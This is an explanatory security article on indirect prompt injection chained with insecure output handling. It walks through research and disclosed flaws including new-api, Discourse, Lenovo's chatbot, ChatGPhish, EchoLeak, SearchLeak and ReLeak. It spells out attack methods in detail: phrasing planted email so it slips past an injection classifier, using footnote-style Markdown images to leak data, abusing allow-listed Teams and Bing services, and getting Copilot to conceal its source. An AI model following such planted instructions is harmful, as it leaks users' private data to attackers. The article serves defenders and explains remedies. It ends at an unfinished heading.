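# Indirect prompt injection as a route to insecure output handling

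## How planted text becomes something another program runs

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies build LLMs into search engines, mail programs, shop assistants and coding tools, where the models read material that the user didn't write, such as web pages, emails and shared documents. Other software often acts on what the models produce. This arrangement has two known security weaknesses. *Indirect prompt injection* means planting instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else. *Insecure output handling* means passing a model's output to another program without adequate checks. Together they let a stranger who can write a web page or product review choose text that a browser, database or command shell then processes inside someone else's system.

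The *sink* is the program or function that acts on the model's output, and the *payload* is the part of the output that does harm there. *Output validation* is any check or conversion that ordinary code applies to the output before a sink receives it.

### One stream of text

When a user asks an assistant a question, the application around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched into a single text, which the model processes as one sequence. A developer can add labels to show where a document begins and ends, but the labels are more text, and nothing enforces them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to applications that mix instructions with other people's data and have no reliable way to keep the boundary. Databases address the equivalent problem with parameterized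 queries, in which a program sends the command and the user's values separately so that a value cannot become a command. An ordinary prompt does not separate them this way, so whether the model obeys a sentence in a fetched document depends on its training and on the wording, and can vary between models.

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the prompt, for example to get a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker never uses the victim's model directly but plants text for it to read. The paper describes several ways to plant the text. Attackers can leave it where a search will find it, such as on a public page, in a code repository or in a document collection. They can also email it to someone whose mail assistant reads incoming messages, or trick users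 into pasting it along with something they copied from a website. They can hide the text by making it invisible to a page's visitors, encoding it, or planting only a short instruction that tells the model to fetch a longer one.

The researchers tried the idea on three kinds of target. The first was a set of chat applications they built on OpenAI models, with mock tools for searching, fetching web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. The second was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. The researchers put instructions in the invisible comments of web pages saved on their own machines, then opened the pages in Microsoft Edge with the chat sidebar open. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. For this test, they put the instructions in a comment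 inside a software package.

The demonstrations look rather different once sorted by what had to happen after the model answered. Several misled a reader and needed nothing more. Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, gave wrong summaries of search results and steered users away from *The New York Times*. Others did nothing until a program acted on the output:

- In the mock mail client, the model forwarded the planted message to the user's contacts, which required a mail tool that sent what the model wrote.
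- A "remote control" attack required a tool that fetched fresh instructions from a mock attacker's server.
- An attack that survived a restart required a notes store that saved the instructions and later handed them back.

Phishing through Bing Chat was only partly automatic, since the chat window turned the model's text into an innocent-looking link but a person still had to click it. Copilot's suggestions likewise do harm only if a programmer accepts and runs them.

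In 2023 the mail, notes and remote-control attacks all ran against simulated sinks. The nearest thing to a live sink was perhaps Bing's own search engine, which received queries that the planted text had garbled. Greshake and colleagues acknowledge this and other limits. They report examples but no success rates, because a rate is hard to define over a shifting conversation, though they say their prompts often worked at the first attempt. The Copilot injections were very sensitive to context and lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The researchers also had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that the EchoLeak attack turned into a channel for private data in 2025. The paper did show that text from a third party could steer a model into producing the output an attacker wanted. It also showed that Bing Chat's filter stopped hostile prompts when a user typed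 them but let the same prompts through when they arrived in a page.

### Two entries on a list that keeps changing its numbers

The standard names for the two weaknesses come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose ranked lists of risks many developers use as checklists. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) summarises OWASP's prompt injection entry as covering any input that alters a model's behaviour, directly or indirectly, in ways the developer did not intend. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* concerns insufficient validation and cleaning of model output before it reaches other components. Because anyone who influences the prompt also influences the output, the entry compares the flaw to giving users "indirect access to additional functionality". The consequences it lists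 are familiar from web security and include cross-site scripting (XSS), in which a web page runs an attacker's script in another person's browser, and server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to a place the attacker cannot reach directly.

The OWASP entry lists "the application is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection attacks" among the conditions that can increase the impact of insecure output handling. One of its scenarios comes close to the whole chain: a user asks a tool to summarise a web page, instructions in the page tell the model to collect sensitive content, and the application sends that content to the attacker's server without validating the output. "Increase the impact" arguably understates the role of indirect injection. Without it, the only person who can direct the output to a sink is the user, who usually has the least to gain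 from attacking their own session.

Classification schemes disagree on where prompt injection ends and insecure output handling begins. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches each OWASP risk to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws. It puts the entries for XSS, database injection and command injection under prompt injection, and those for faulty escaping and the unsafe unpacking of stored data under output handling. OWASP's output-handling entry, however, includes XSS and database injection. For an incident that used both weaknesses, either category would be defensible.

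The entry's number has also changed between OWASP lists, so an advisory that cites "LLM02" or "LLM05" without a year is ambiguous. In the 2023 list, LLM02 was Insecure Output Handling. The 2025 list renamed that entry Improper Output Handling and moved it to LLM05, while LLM02 became Sensitive Information Disclosure. OWASP (2026) published a newer list on August 3, 2026. Improper output handling is LLM10 in that list, according to the mapping in Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026). LLM02 is still sensitive information disclosure.

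The entry's drop to tenth place reflects a new ranking method rather than a narrower risk. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry grew and now names terminals that interpret control codes and display software that automatically fetches resources mentioned in a model's output. OWASP gave a quarter of the ranking's weight to 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and the rest to a practitioner vote. On the incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to defenders working hard against it, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count alone cannot confirm it. If a database records a combined attack by its final effect, such as leaked data or a running script, the injection that began it could also go uncounted.

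### Plant, retrieve, steer, emit, execute

The combined attack has five steps. An attacker *plants* text, an application *retrieves* it, the text *steers* the model, the model *emits* a payload, and a sink *executes* it. A harmless version shows that the attack can work without a large error in any one component.

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that summarises customer reviews. A customer writes two honest sentences about a kettle, then a third asking any AI that summarises the reviews to end with the word "whistle" inside the HTML tag for bold type. The ordinary review page displays the tag as plain characters because the shop's developers expected customers to type strange things and applied *output encoding*, which rewrites special characters so that the browser doesn't treat them as HTML. But the assistant's summary reaches the page by another route, and the developers didn't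 think to encode it.

| Step | Component | What it receives | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Review form and database | A review from a logged-in customer | A review is only something for people to read |
| Retrieve | The assistant's search code | A shopper's question, then the latest kettle reviews | Anything in the shop's own database is safe to pass on |
| Steer | The language model | The shop's instructions, the question and the reviews, as one text | No enforced difference between those parts |
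| Emit | The code that builds the page | A summary ending in a tagged word | Text from the shop's own assistant is the shop's own text |
| Execute | The shopper's browser | A page from the shop's address | The shop intended all the markup in the page |

The shopper sees a decent summary with an odd bold word at the end. The bold word is harmless, but a browser that accepts this tag from the shop would generally accept a script from the shop too, and the script would run in the shopper's session even though the shopper had only asked about a kettle. Each component followed its own rules, but the reviewer's text was treated as more trustworthy at each step, as it went from a customer's remark to the shop's data to part of the shop's own page.

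If the developers encode the summary too, the browser prints the tag as characters and the last step fails. The model has still followed the reviewer's instruction, though, and the summary still ends in "whistle". If the reviewer had asked for praise of the kettle instead of a bold word, the encoder would have left the praise unchanged, since it would contain no special characters. This is indirect prompt injection without insecure output handling, as happened to the Bing Chat user who read that Einstein had no Nobel Prize.

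Insecure output handling can also cause harm without planted text. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a chat feature turns users' requests into database queries, a user asks for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it. The flaw in the shop's page can also show up by accident, with no attacker involved. If a shopper asks the assistant how to make text bold on a web page and the model answers with an example tag, the page applies the tag instead of showing it.

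Fixing either weakness completely would break the chain, but only insecure output handling lends itself to a complete fix. An encoder applies its rule to every summary, whatever the model wrote, whereas a model only tends to resist planted text. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 list similarly advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

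### What people have planted on real pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched the public web for planted instructions, the first step of the chain. They used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for reachable machines. They searched for 3,963 telltale phrases, and reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed prompt injection. Of 31,206 candidates, 15,387 were real injections, on 11,722 pages.

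That is a small share of the web. In the Common Crawl portion, which is the fair basis for a rate, 9,676 pages carried an injection, or about eight in every million addresses. This is a lower bound because the phrase search misses disguised or non-English instructions, and the archive holds few pages that require a login and none that a site shows only to AI visitors. Site operators had placed about four-fifths of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Comments and other user contributions, the category closest to the kettle review, made up 220 of the injections, or 1.8%.

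Most of the authors wanted to annoy or repel bots. The researchers allowed one injection to carry several labels, so the categories overlap:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt the reading system, nearly all of them by demanding garbage such as random numbers.
- 4,093 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted material from reuse.
- 3,096 tried to make an AI visitor reveal itself.
- 2,632 told the model to drop its instructions for no clear purpose.
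- 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate.
- 13 tried to extract hidden instructions or secrets.

Only 157 injections, about 1% of the total, were clearly aimed at a downstream program. They appeared on 141 pages across 24 hosts, and the researchers label them "command injection". These injections included instructions to produce database or shell commands that delete data, which remain text until a database or shell runs them. A looser count could add some of the 598 honeypots, which site owners set to catch bots by telling an agent to contact an outside address or take some other revealing action. Even so, very few people appear to have been attempting the full chain on open web pages in late 2025. Activity may have grown since then. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

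The same researchers also tested whether models obey planted instructions by giving 100 of the injections to 13 models, each in four page formats, and asking for a summary. The models' output was not passed to any sink, so the 5,200 runs measure only steering and nothing later in the chain. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, which strips out the signs that a passage was hidden, and small models reading plain text reached 8%. Full HTML gave 1.1%, but that figure understates the models' compliance because a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, usually when the page was too long for the model to take in. The prompts were also crude, mostly variations on "ignore all previous instructions", and an attacker targeting a particular assistant could refine the wording against it. In six runs the model pointed out the injection and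 complied anyway, in one case by switching to German.

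## New-api and Discourse: model output that runs as script in a browser

Nothing acted on the models' answers in that test, but in new-api, a browser could run code contained in a model's answer. New-api is an open-source gateway that organisations install between their users and various companies' language models. The flaw was in its *playground*, a chat page for trying out the models. The maintainers disclosed the flaw in February 2026, and it is listed as CVE-2026-25802 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software flaws.

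### A user asks for a script and the browser runs it

Chat models usually write in Markdown, which marks bold text with asterisks and links with brackets, and chat pages convert it to HTML for display. GCVE's *New API has Potential XSS in its MarkdownRenderer component* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which traces the flaw to about twenty lines of the component that does this conversion in new-api. To preview HTML from the model, the component inserted it directly into the page through a feature of React, the library used to build the page. React normally encodes text before displaying it, but this feature skips that step, which is why React's developers named it `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`.

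In the maintainers' demonstration, which involved no attacker, a user asked the model in Chinese for a script that jumps to Google. The model replied with a complete web page and an explanation, and the user's browser went to Google without a click. The reply contained two automatic redirects: a script, and a refresh tag that tells the browser to load another address after one second. Browsers generally ignore script tags inserted in this way, so the refresh tag may have caused the redirect, in which case a filter that removed only script tags would not have stopped it. The gateway also saved the chat, so the code ran again whenever the user reopened it.

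The new-api advisory documents insecure output handling, but the danger it describes is a model service that someone has "altered to output unintended codes". Planted text could plausibly produce the same result. For instance, a user might paste in a document that tells the model to end its summary with a particular piece of HTML. The advisory does not describe this, and the link to indirect injection is an inference by third parties. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-25802* (2026) uses the term, and CodeAnt AI names shared documents and connected data sources as possible routes.

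No such inference is needed for a similar flaw in NoteGen, a note-taking application, because Rapid7 describes a reference file, part of an add-on "skill" for the assistant, that instructs the model to write HTML. NoteGen inserted the model's answer into its window without checking it. The published example uses an image tag with code that runs when the image fails to load, so it needs no script tag.

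Code running in a page from the gateway's own address can generally do what the logged-in user can do there, such as read what the page shows, change settings and send requests in the user's name. CVE Reports lists two consequences that the maintainers do not claim: session hijacking, in which the attacker takes over the victim's login, and, if the victim is an administrator, running code on the server.

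CVELogic's *New API has Potential XSS in its MarkdownRenderer component* (2026) lists two severity ratings on the standard ten-point scale, a "high" 7.6 and a "medium" 5.4. The 7.6, which is also the advisory's rating, is based on serious tampering but no loss of confidential information. That fits a forced redirect better than a stolen session, since an attacker with access to someone's account could presumably read confidential information there. The 5.4 is based on a little tampering and a little loss of confidential information, so the ratings don't settle whether the flaw allows session theft. A separate forecast put the chance that attackers would use the flaw at 0.03%.

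The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.10.8-alpha.9 by moving the preview into a *sandboxed frame*, a page within the page that the browser restricts. In the code that CVE Reports shows, the frame has no permission to run scripts. Users still see the HTML the model generated, including any images or misleading text, but scripts in it do not run.

### A forum post that reaches a moderator

Discourse is open-source forum software with an optional feature that uses a language model to flag suspicious posts for staff. The model's comments appear in a Review Queue for moderators. According to GCVE's *Discourse has Stored XSS in AI Triage Automation* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-27740, the page displayed the model's raw output with `htmlSafe`, which marks text as HTML that needs no encoding. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model return a payload that would run when a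 staff member viewed the flagged post.

The Discourse record uses the term "prompt injection", but the case fits the definition of indirect prompt injection. The attacker writes a post, the model processes it for the forum's staff, and the harm falls on a moderator who never used the model. The record documents the whole chain as a possible attack but does not report an attack on a real forum.

SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-27740*, which carries a notice that its text is AI-generated, describes the attack. The attacker needs only an ordinary account. Discourse stores the model's reply as part of the reason for the flag, and the script in it runs when a staff member opens it. The script could then steal the staff member's session or act as an administrator. OSV's *Discourse has Stored XSS in AI Triage Automation* (2026) lists a medium severity score of 5.1. This score uses a newer version of the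 scale than new-api's 7.6, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, it is odd that the flaw with the clearer path from ordinary account to administrator has the lower score.

Discourse builds the flag message from a template with slots for the model's answer and the automation's name. The fix is a small change that, in the patch lines SentinelOne quotes, encodes both values before inserting them into the template. Markup from the model then appears as plain characters, while the developers' own markup in the template still works.

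This stops the script, but the attacker may still influence the moderation, which an encoder can't prevent. Text in a post could make the model give a false reason for flagging it, or not flag it at all, in which case the post might never reach the queue.

### Lenovo's chatbot and the typed prompt

In August 2025 the news site Cybernews reported a flaw in Lena, the support chatbot on Lenovo's website. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot*, the researchers typed a prompt of about 400 characters that began with a normal question about a laptop's specifications and then asked for the answer in HTML and other formats. The resulting markup could run scripts and steal session cookies, the tokens a website uses to recognise a logged-in browser.

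This is direct injection, but it can harm people other than the attacker, because scripts in a support chat can run in the browsers of staff who later open the conversation. Cybernews' *Lenovo "Lena" AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes scripts running on corporate machines and a possible compromise of the support system. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) classed the case as a hazard rather than an incident because the reporting did not specify an actual breach.

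A defence that treats documents as untrusted and the user as trusted would not have protected Lenovo, because the instruction came from the user. Encoding the chatbot's answers would have stopped the script from running, whether the instruction came from the user or a document.

### What encoding changes

Take the kettle summary again, with its unwanted bold word. The first line below is what the model wrote, and the second is what an encoder sends to the browser:

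```
<b>whistle</b>
&lt;b&gt;whistle&lt;/b&gt;
```

In HTML, `&lt;` displays a less-than sign and `&gt;` displays a greater-than sign. The shopper therefore sees the characters of the first line, including the tag, and no bold text. An HTML encoder typically replaces the two angle brackets, the ampersand, and the single and double quotation marks.

Output encoding converts every angle bracket, whether it came from a planted review, a typed prompt or an honest request for sample code. A script tag can't begin without an angle bracket, so cleverer wording in the planted text doesn't help an attacker get past the encoder. A detector that looks for hostile prompts, by contrast, relies on guesswork and will sometimes be wrong. Encoding would also have been better for the new-api user, who had asked for code and would have seen it on the screen.

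The encoder has to match the place where the text will go. Link addresses and script blocks have their own special characters, and an address that begins with `javascript:` can run code when someone clicks it, even if it contains no angle brackets.

The security company Escape offers a plausible explanation for why several projects left out such an old and simple remedy. Developers could once trust the text a page displayed because a known, logged-in person had typed it into a field they had built. Model output has no such author, but it arrives from the site's own address in reply to a request the page made, so developers can make the same mistake as the kettle shop. Whatever the reason, the mistake keeps recurring. Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), a June advisory for a module of the website-building system, reports possible XSS when the module previews model-generated HTML.

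### Keeping some of the formatting

Encoding everything would also remove the headings, tables and links that people want in an answer. One compromise is to encode raw HTML but still convert Markdown. A *fix* to the chat page of llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, does this, so HTML tags in an answer appear as literal text and ordinary Markdown still works.

*Sanitising* keeps the HTML tags and attributes judged safe and deletes the rest. Unlike encoding, it depends on judging every kind of tag correctly, and later changes can make the cleaned HTML unsafe again. HackerOne's *Secure Markdown Rendering in React* therefore advises developers to run DOMPurify, a widely used sanitiser, immediately before the HTML enters the page.

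Helicone is a tool for monitoring language-model applications. A code change that Helicone accepted in February, *security* (ink-the-squid, 2026), explains that one component of the chat display let raw HTML through and another cleaned only link and image tags. Any other dangerous HTML reached the browser, where it could have let an attacker take over an account.

Sandboxed frames can also be insecure when they allow scripts. ChatGPT uses such frames to preview small interactive programs that the model writes. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, summarises an attack by the firm Parameter Labs in which code inside the frame sent a message to the surrounding page. A mathematics keyboard on that page inserted the message as HTML, which opened a second, unrestricted frame. The attack then bypassed the site's rules on script sources to run a script. The victim only had to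 open a shared link, so this was not indirect injection. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability and paid a $5,000 bounty. New-api's stricter frame would not have run the script that began the attack.

### ChatGPhish: a payload with no script in it

On May 29, 2026 the security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, an attack that none of these script defences would stop. The researchers added instructions to the front page of a project on GitHub, the code-hosting site, then opened the page in Firefox and used a menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it. The instructions looked like a formatting requirement. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, then added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to a site the researchers had chosen.

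They varied the payload in two ways:

- An image of a QR code replaced the link. A user who scans it with a phone moves to a second device, away from the desktop browser's warnings about suspicious addresses.
- An image loaded through a link-shortening service, which sent a request to the researchers' server each time the answer appeared. The server recorded the user's network address, browser type and the time. That is enough to show that somebody had ChatGPT summarise the page, but it includes none of the conversation.

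The researchers got the same results with an ordinary web page they hosted themselves, so a quirk of GitHub wasn't the cause. Permiso also stresses that Firefox isn't at fault, since it only passes the page to ChatGPT. The write-up includes demonstrations but no success rates, so how often the trick works is unknown.

An HTML encoder that runs before the Markdown conversion leaves a payload of Markdown links and images almost unchanged, because a Markdown link consists of square brackets, round brackets and an address. The page then turns it into a valid link. A sanitiser would normally permit both the link and the image. Blocking all links would work, but people ask ChatGPT for sources and expect to click on them.

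Permiso notes that ChatGPT displayed the attacker's links without showing where they came from, so a reader could not tell them from ChatGPT's own. Code that tracked which addresses came from the summarised page could label those links and block images at those addresses from loading automatically. That would stop the tracking request and hide the QR code. A careless reader could still click a labelled link, and a fake alert that gave a telephone number instead of a link would pass every check described so far.

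OpenAI did not treat the report as a new vulnerability. According to Permiso's timeline, it first submitted the report on April 29, alleging XSS, phishing and data exfiltration in the title. OpenAI marked it "Not Reproducible" the next day because it lacked detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on May 1 and dropped XSS from the title. None of the published demonstrations runs a script. OpenAI first marked the fuller version "Not Applicable" and later called it a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that OpenAI already knew of the problem. Permiso asked for further discussion on May 7 and published three weeks later.

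There is a case for the first classification. According to eWeek's *'ChatGPhish' Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026), the issue does not compromise ChatGPT itself, and the phishing still needs a person to click or scan. The image request needs no user action, though, because the browser sends it to an address the attacker chose as soon as the answer appears. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) reports that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the behaviour on the day of publication. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT displays these links and images.

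## Microsoft 365 Copilot: private data sent out through image addresses

In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, the image address carried private data, whereas the tracking image in Permiso's attack carried nothing from the conversation. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can email them, and Copilot searches those emails too.

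An image address can carry data because a browser sends the address to the server when it requests the picture. If the address ends in "colour=blue", the server can record the word "blue" even if it has no picture to send back.

### EchoLeak from email to image request

Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, discovered the flaw, which has the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the team's own account. The attack follows the same five steps as the kettle review:

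1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. Any sender address will do.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about some routine matter, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The instructions steer the model into picking out the most sensitive information it has in front of it.
4. The model writes an answer that includes an image, with that information in the image's address.
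5. The employee's browser displays the answer and requests the image, which delivers the information to the attacker's server.

The second step depends on the employee asking a question that brings up the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email whose sections were each presented as a guide to a common office topic, such as staff leave, and each repeated the instructions. They also considered a subtler way of making the text match many different searches, but they couldn't tune it without knowing which search model Copilot used. The simpler method was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics.

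Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything in it, though they do have to use Copilot. The attacker can't browse the mailbox freely, since the model can leak only what is in its context at that moment: the chat so far, the documents fetched for the question, and details loaded in advance, such as the user's name. That could still be a lot, since a question about salaries would presumably bring salary documents into the context.

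Copilot normally tells the user which sources it used, but it followed an instruction in the email not to mention that email. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based largely on Aim Labs' account, the most suspicious thing the employee would have seen was a broken link or image.

### Why three defences failed

Microsoft had put three obstacles in the way, one before the model and two after it.

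The first was a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them from reaching the model. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Office emails often ask people to compile or forward things, so a detector that blocked every instruction would block much ordinary mail. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that good datasets of real injections for training classifiers are scarce.

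The second defence removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers. This output validation would have stopped the attack if it had been complete, but it only caught links written in Markdown's common form, where the address comes directly after the link's text. It missed a less common form that puts the address elsewhere under a label, like a footnote. The filter also missed images written this way, so the attack no longer needed the user to click a link.

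The third was a *content security policy* (CSP), a website's instruction to the browser about which addresses it may load material from. Copilot's policy included an allow-list for images, so the browser refused to request a picture from the researchers' own server. But the version of the list that Ravia reproduces has 29 distinct entries, most of them for Microsoft services, and 11 cover every subdomain of an address. The researchers looked for a service on the list that would forward a request to their server.

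They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams fetched content from outside addresses without requiring the victim to accept anything. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then contacted the researchers' server with the private data still in the address.

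Willison's (2025) comment *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, which has the same title as Ravia's article, describes the Teams address as an open redirect, which sends the browser on to another site. According to Aim Labs, Microsoft's server made the second request itself. The difference matters for defence because a browser also checks redirects against the policy but can't check a request that one server sends to another.

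### How the records classify it

Reddy and Gujral match each step to OWASP's 2023 list. They put the email with hidden instructions under prompt injection (LLM01) and the outside link in the answer under insecure output handling (LLM02). They put the request through Teams under both LLM02 and sensitive information disclosure. They classify the image step as disclosure alone, which seems a bit arbitrary because the link and the image got through the same flaw in the same filter. Still, they treat EchoLeak as a combination of prompt injection and insecure output handling.

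Aim Labs also cites LLM02 but gives no year, and may mean the 2025 list, where that number no longer refers to output handling.

The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), classifies the flaw as CWE-74, the general category for injection flaws. The category's full name begins "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component", which is close to a definition of insecure output handling. However, because the category is general and the record's one-sentence summary uses the phrase "AI command injection", Microsoft may have had the email in mind rather than the image.

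Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both factored in a serious loss of confidential information. Microsoft also factored in some tampering and an effect beyond the vulnerable component.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began fixing it in the spring, deployed the fix on its own servers in May and published the advisory on June 11, the day Aim Labs disclosed the attack. Nobody is known to have used the attack against a real organisation. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation three days after disclosure. Because Microsoft runs the service, outsiders can do little to check this.

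### Was it a first?

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production AI system, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison disagrees, saying that the same kind of leak, with private data placed in a Markdown address, had already appeared in "a dozen different products".

Aim Labs makes a narrower claim that may hold despite this objection. It acknowledges that earlier attacks extracted data, but says they either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious document or could leak only very limited data. EchoLeak needed only an email and an ordinary question, and it could reach anything in the context. That may well have been new in a widely used product. But "weaponising" is too strong a word for demonstrating a flaw that Microsoft fixed before any known attacker used it.

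The two sides also disagree about vocabulary. Aim Labs proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data. Ravia argues that precise names lead to precise defences. For example, once programmers had a name for stack overflows, a kind of memory error, they could build a safeguard specifically against them. Willison sees no new pattern that needs a name, and thinks any system that combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out will have this problem. Willison's account is probably more useful to defenders, since it gives them three things to look for, and ordinary code can block the last.

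### SearchLeak: the image loaded before the check

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to make Copilot put private data in an image address. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains the attack. Microsoft rated the vulnerability, CVE-2026-42824, as critical and fixed it.

In SearchLeak, the attacker sent the victim a link to Microsoft's own site instead of planting an email. The part of the address that normally holds a search query contained instructions. When the victim clicked, Copilot's search page followed the instructions, using the victim's access to mail, calendar and files. In the demonstration, Copilot looked up an email and put its title in an image address. Email titles are worth stealing because they often contain security codes.

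This attack is hard to classify as either direct or indirect prompt injection. An attacker wrote the instructions, but they reached the model as the user's own request and not in a retrieved document. As in the Lenovo case, a defence that distrusted only documents would have missed them. The attack is also less powerful than EchoLeak because the victim must click a link, though the link points to a genuine Microsoft address, so users and phishing filters have little reason to suspect it.

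Microsoft had an output check that wrapped the finished answer in a code block, so that the browser would display any HTML as text. But Copilot shows its answers as it writes them, and the wrapping came only at the end. According to Varonis, the browser requested the image as soon as it read the image tag in the half-written answer, so the data had already been sent when the check ran, even though the final page looked safe.

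The request still had to satisfy the CSP, so this time the researchers used Bing, whose image search takes a picture's address and has Microsoft's servers fetch the picture. Bing was already on the allow-list that Aim Labs had published in June 2025, so removing or repairing only Teams, the service EchoLeak used, would have left this route open.

### ReLeak: three more ways out

On December 3, 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks and renamed Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click chains that use emails to steal data. Each begins like EchoLeak, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. The attacks differ in how they send the data out, as *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains.

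| Flaw | What Copilot produced | What sent the data out | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-124115 | An answer with an image address | The browser, then Bing's servers | November 15 |
| CVE-2026-124132 | A Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link | Microsoft's background processing of stored files | November 11 |
| CVE-2026-78501 | Python code | The code interpreter in which Copilot runs such code | September 17 |

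With the generated files, the data left after the conversation was over. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email") that in the researchers' tests, Microsoft's servers sent it between one and eight minutes later, even if nobody had opened the document. No CSP could have prevented this, because no browser made the request. Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that the code interpreter had no network access, but the researchers broke the isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft raised its severity score for that flaw from 7.4 to 8.6.

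Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, and knew of no affected customers when it published. ReLeak was research that Cato disclosed to Microsoft, and there is no known campaign, though some headlines suggest one. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, a TechRadar article (Fadilpašić, 2026), refers to a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

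Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial reason to say this, but the evidence mostly supports it. Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three chains, and the image chain used a route through Bing much like the one in SearchLeak and needed no click. However, the file and interpreter chains used other Copilot functions rather than simply reopening EchoLeak, so they may reflect the number of functions Microsoft has given the assistant more than the quality of the earlier repair.

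Antipov also reports that the team used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. The refusals suggest that Copilot resisted at least some of the attempts. But because software can now keep trying variations, a defence that stops most attempts gives less protection than it used to.

### Checking the address instead of the spelling

The link filter EchoLeak bypassed failed because it looked for only one way of writing a link. A sturdier filter would inspect the Markdown converter's output, where every way of writing an image has become the same kind of element with an address attached. But the filter was meant to allow internal links, and the final version of EchoLeak used a Microsoft Teams address. If the filter had counted all of Microsoft's domains as internal, it could have detected the image and still let it through.

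The remedy for SearchLeak is to apply the check to each piece of the answer before the browser receives it. Taler recommends sanitising during display rather than afterwards. Developers can still show answers word by word, since an encoder can convert an angle bracket as soon as it arrives. But if the page also displays Markdown images, they need a separate rule for the image addresses.

The allow-list is the hardest of these checks to repair. A CSP controls which server the browser contacts, but not what that server does next. Taler advises security teams to treat any listed domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way for data to leak. This is sound advice, but it is laborious to follow because somebody would have to know every function of every service on the list, including functions that other teams add later. Developers can reduce this work by listing a particular folder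 of images instead of a whole domain, which would exclude a forwarding service elsewhere on the same site.

Checks on the incoming email are a weaker substitute. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft has begun to strip images and footnote-style links from outside content before Copilot reads it. This removes ready-made addresses, but the model can still assemble one from a description in plain words. They also report an option to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some contexts. That would have stopped EchoLeak at the second step, but it makes Copilot much less useful because it can't draw on mail from customers and suppliers.

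### What it would cost to load no external images

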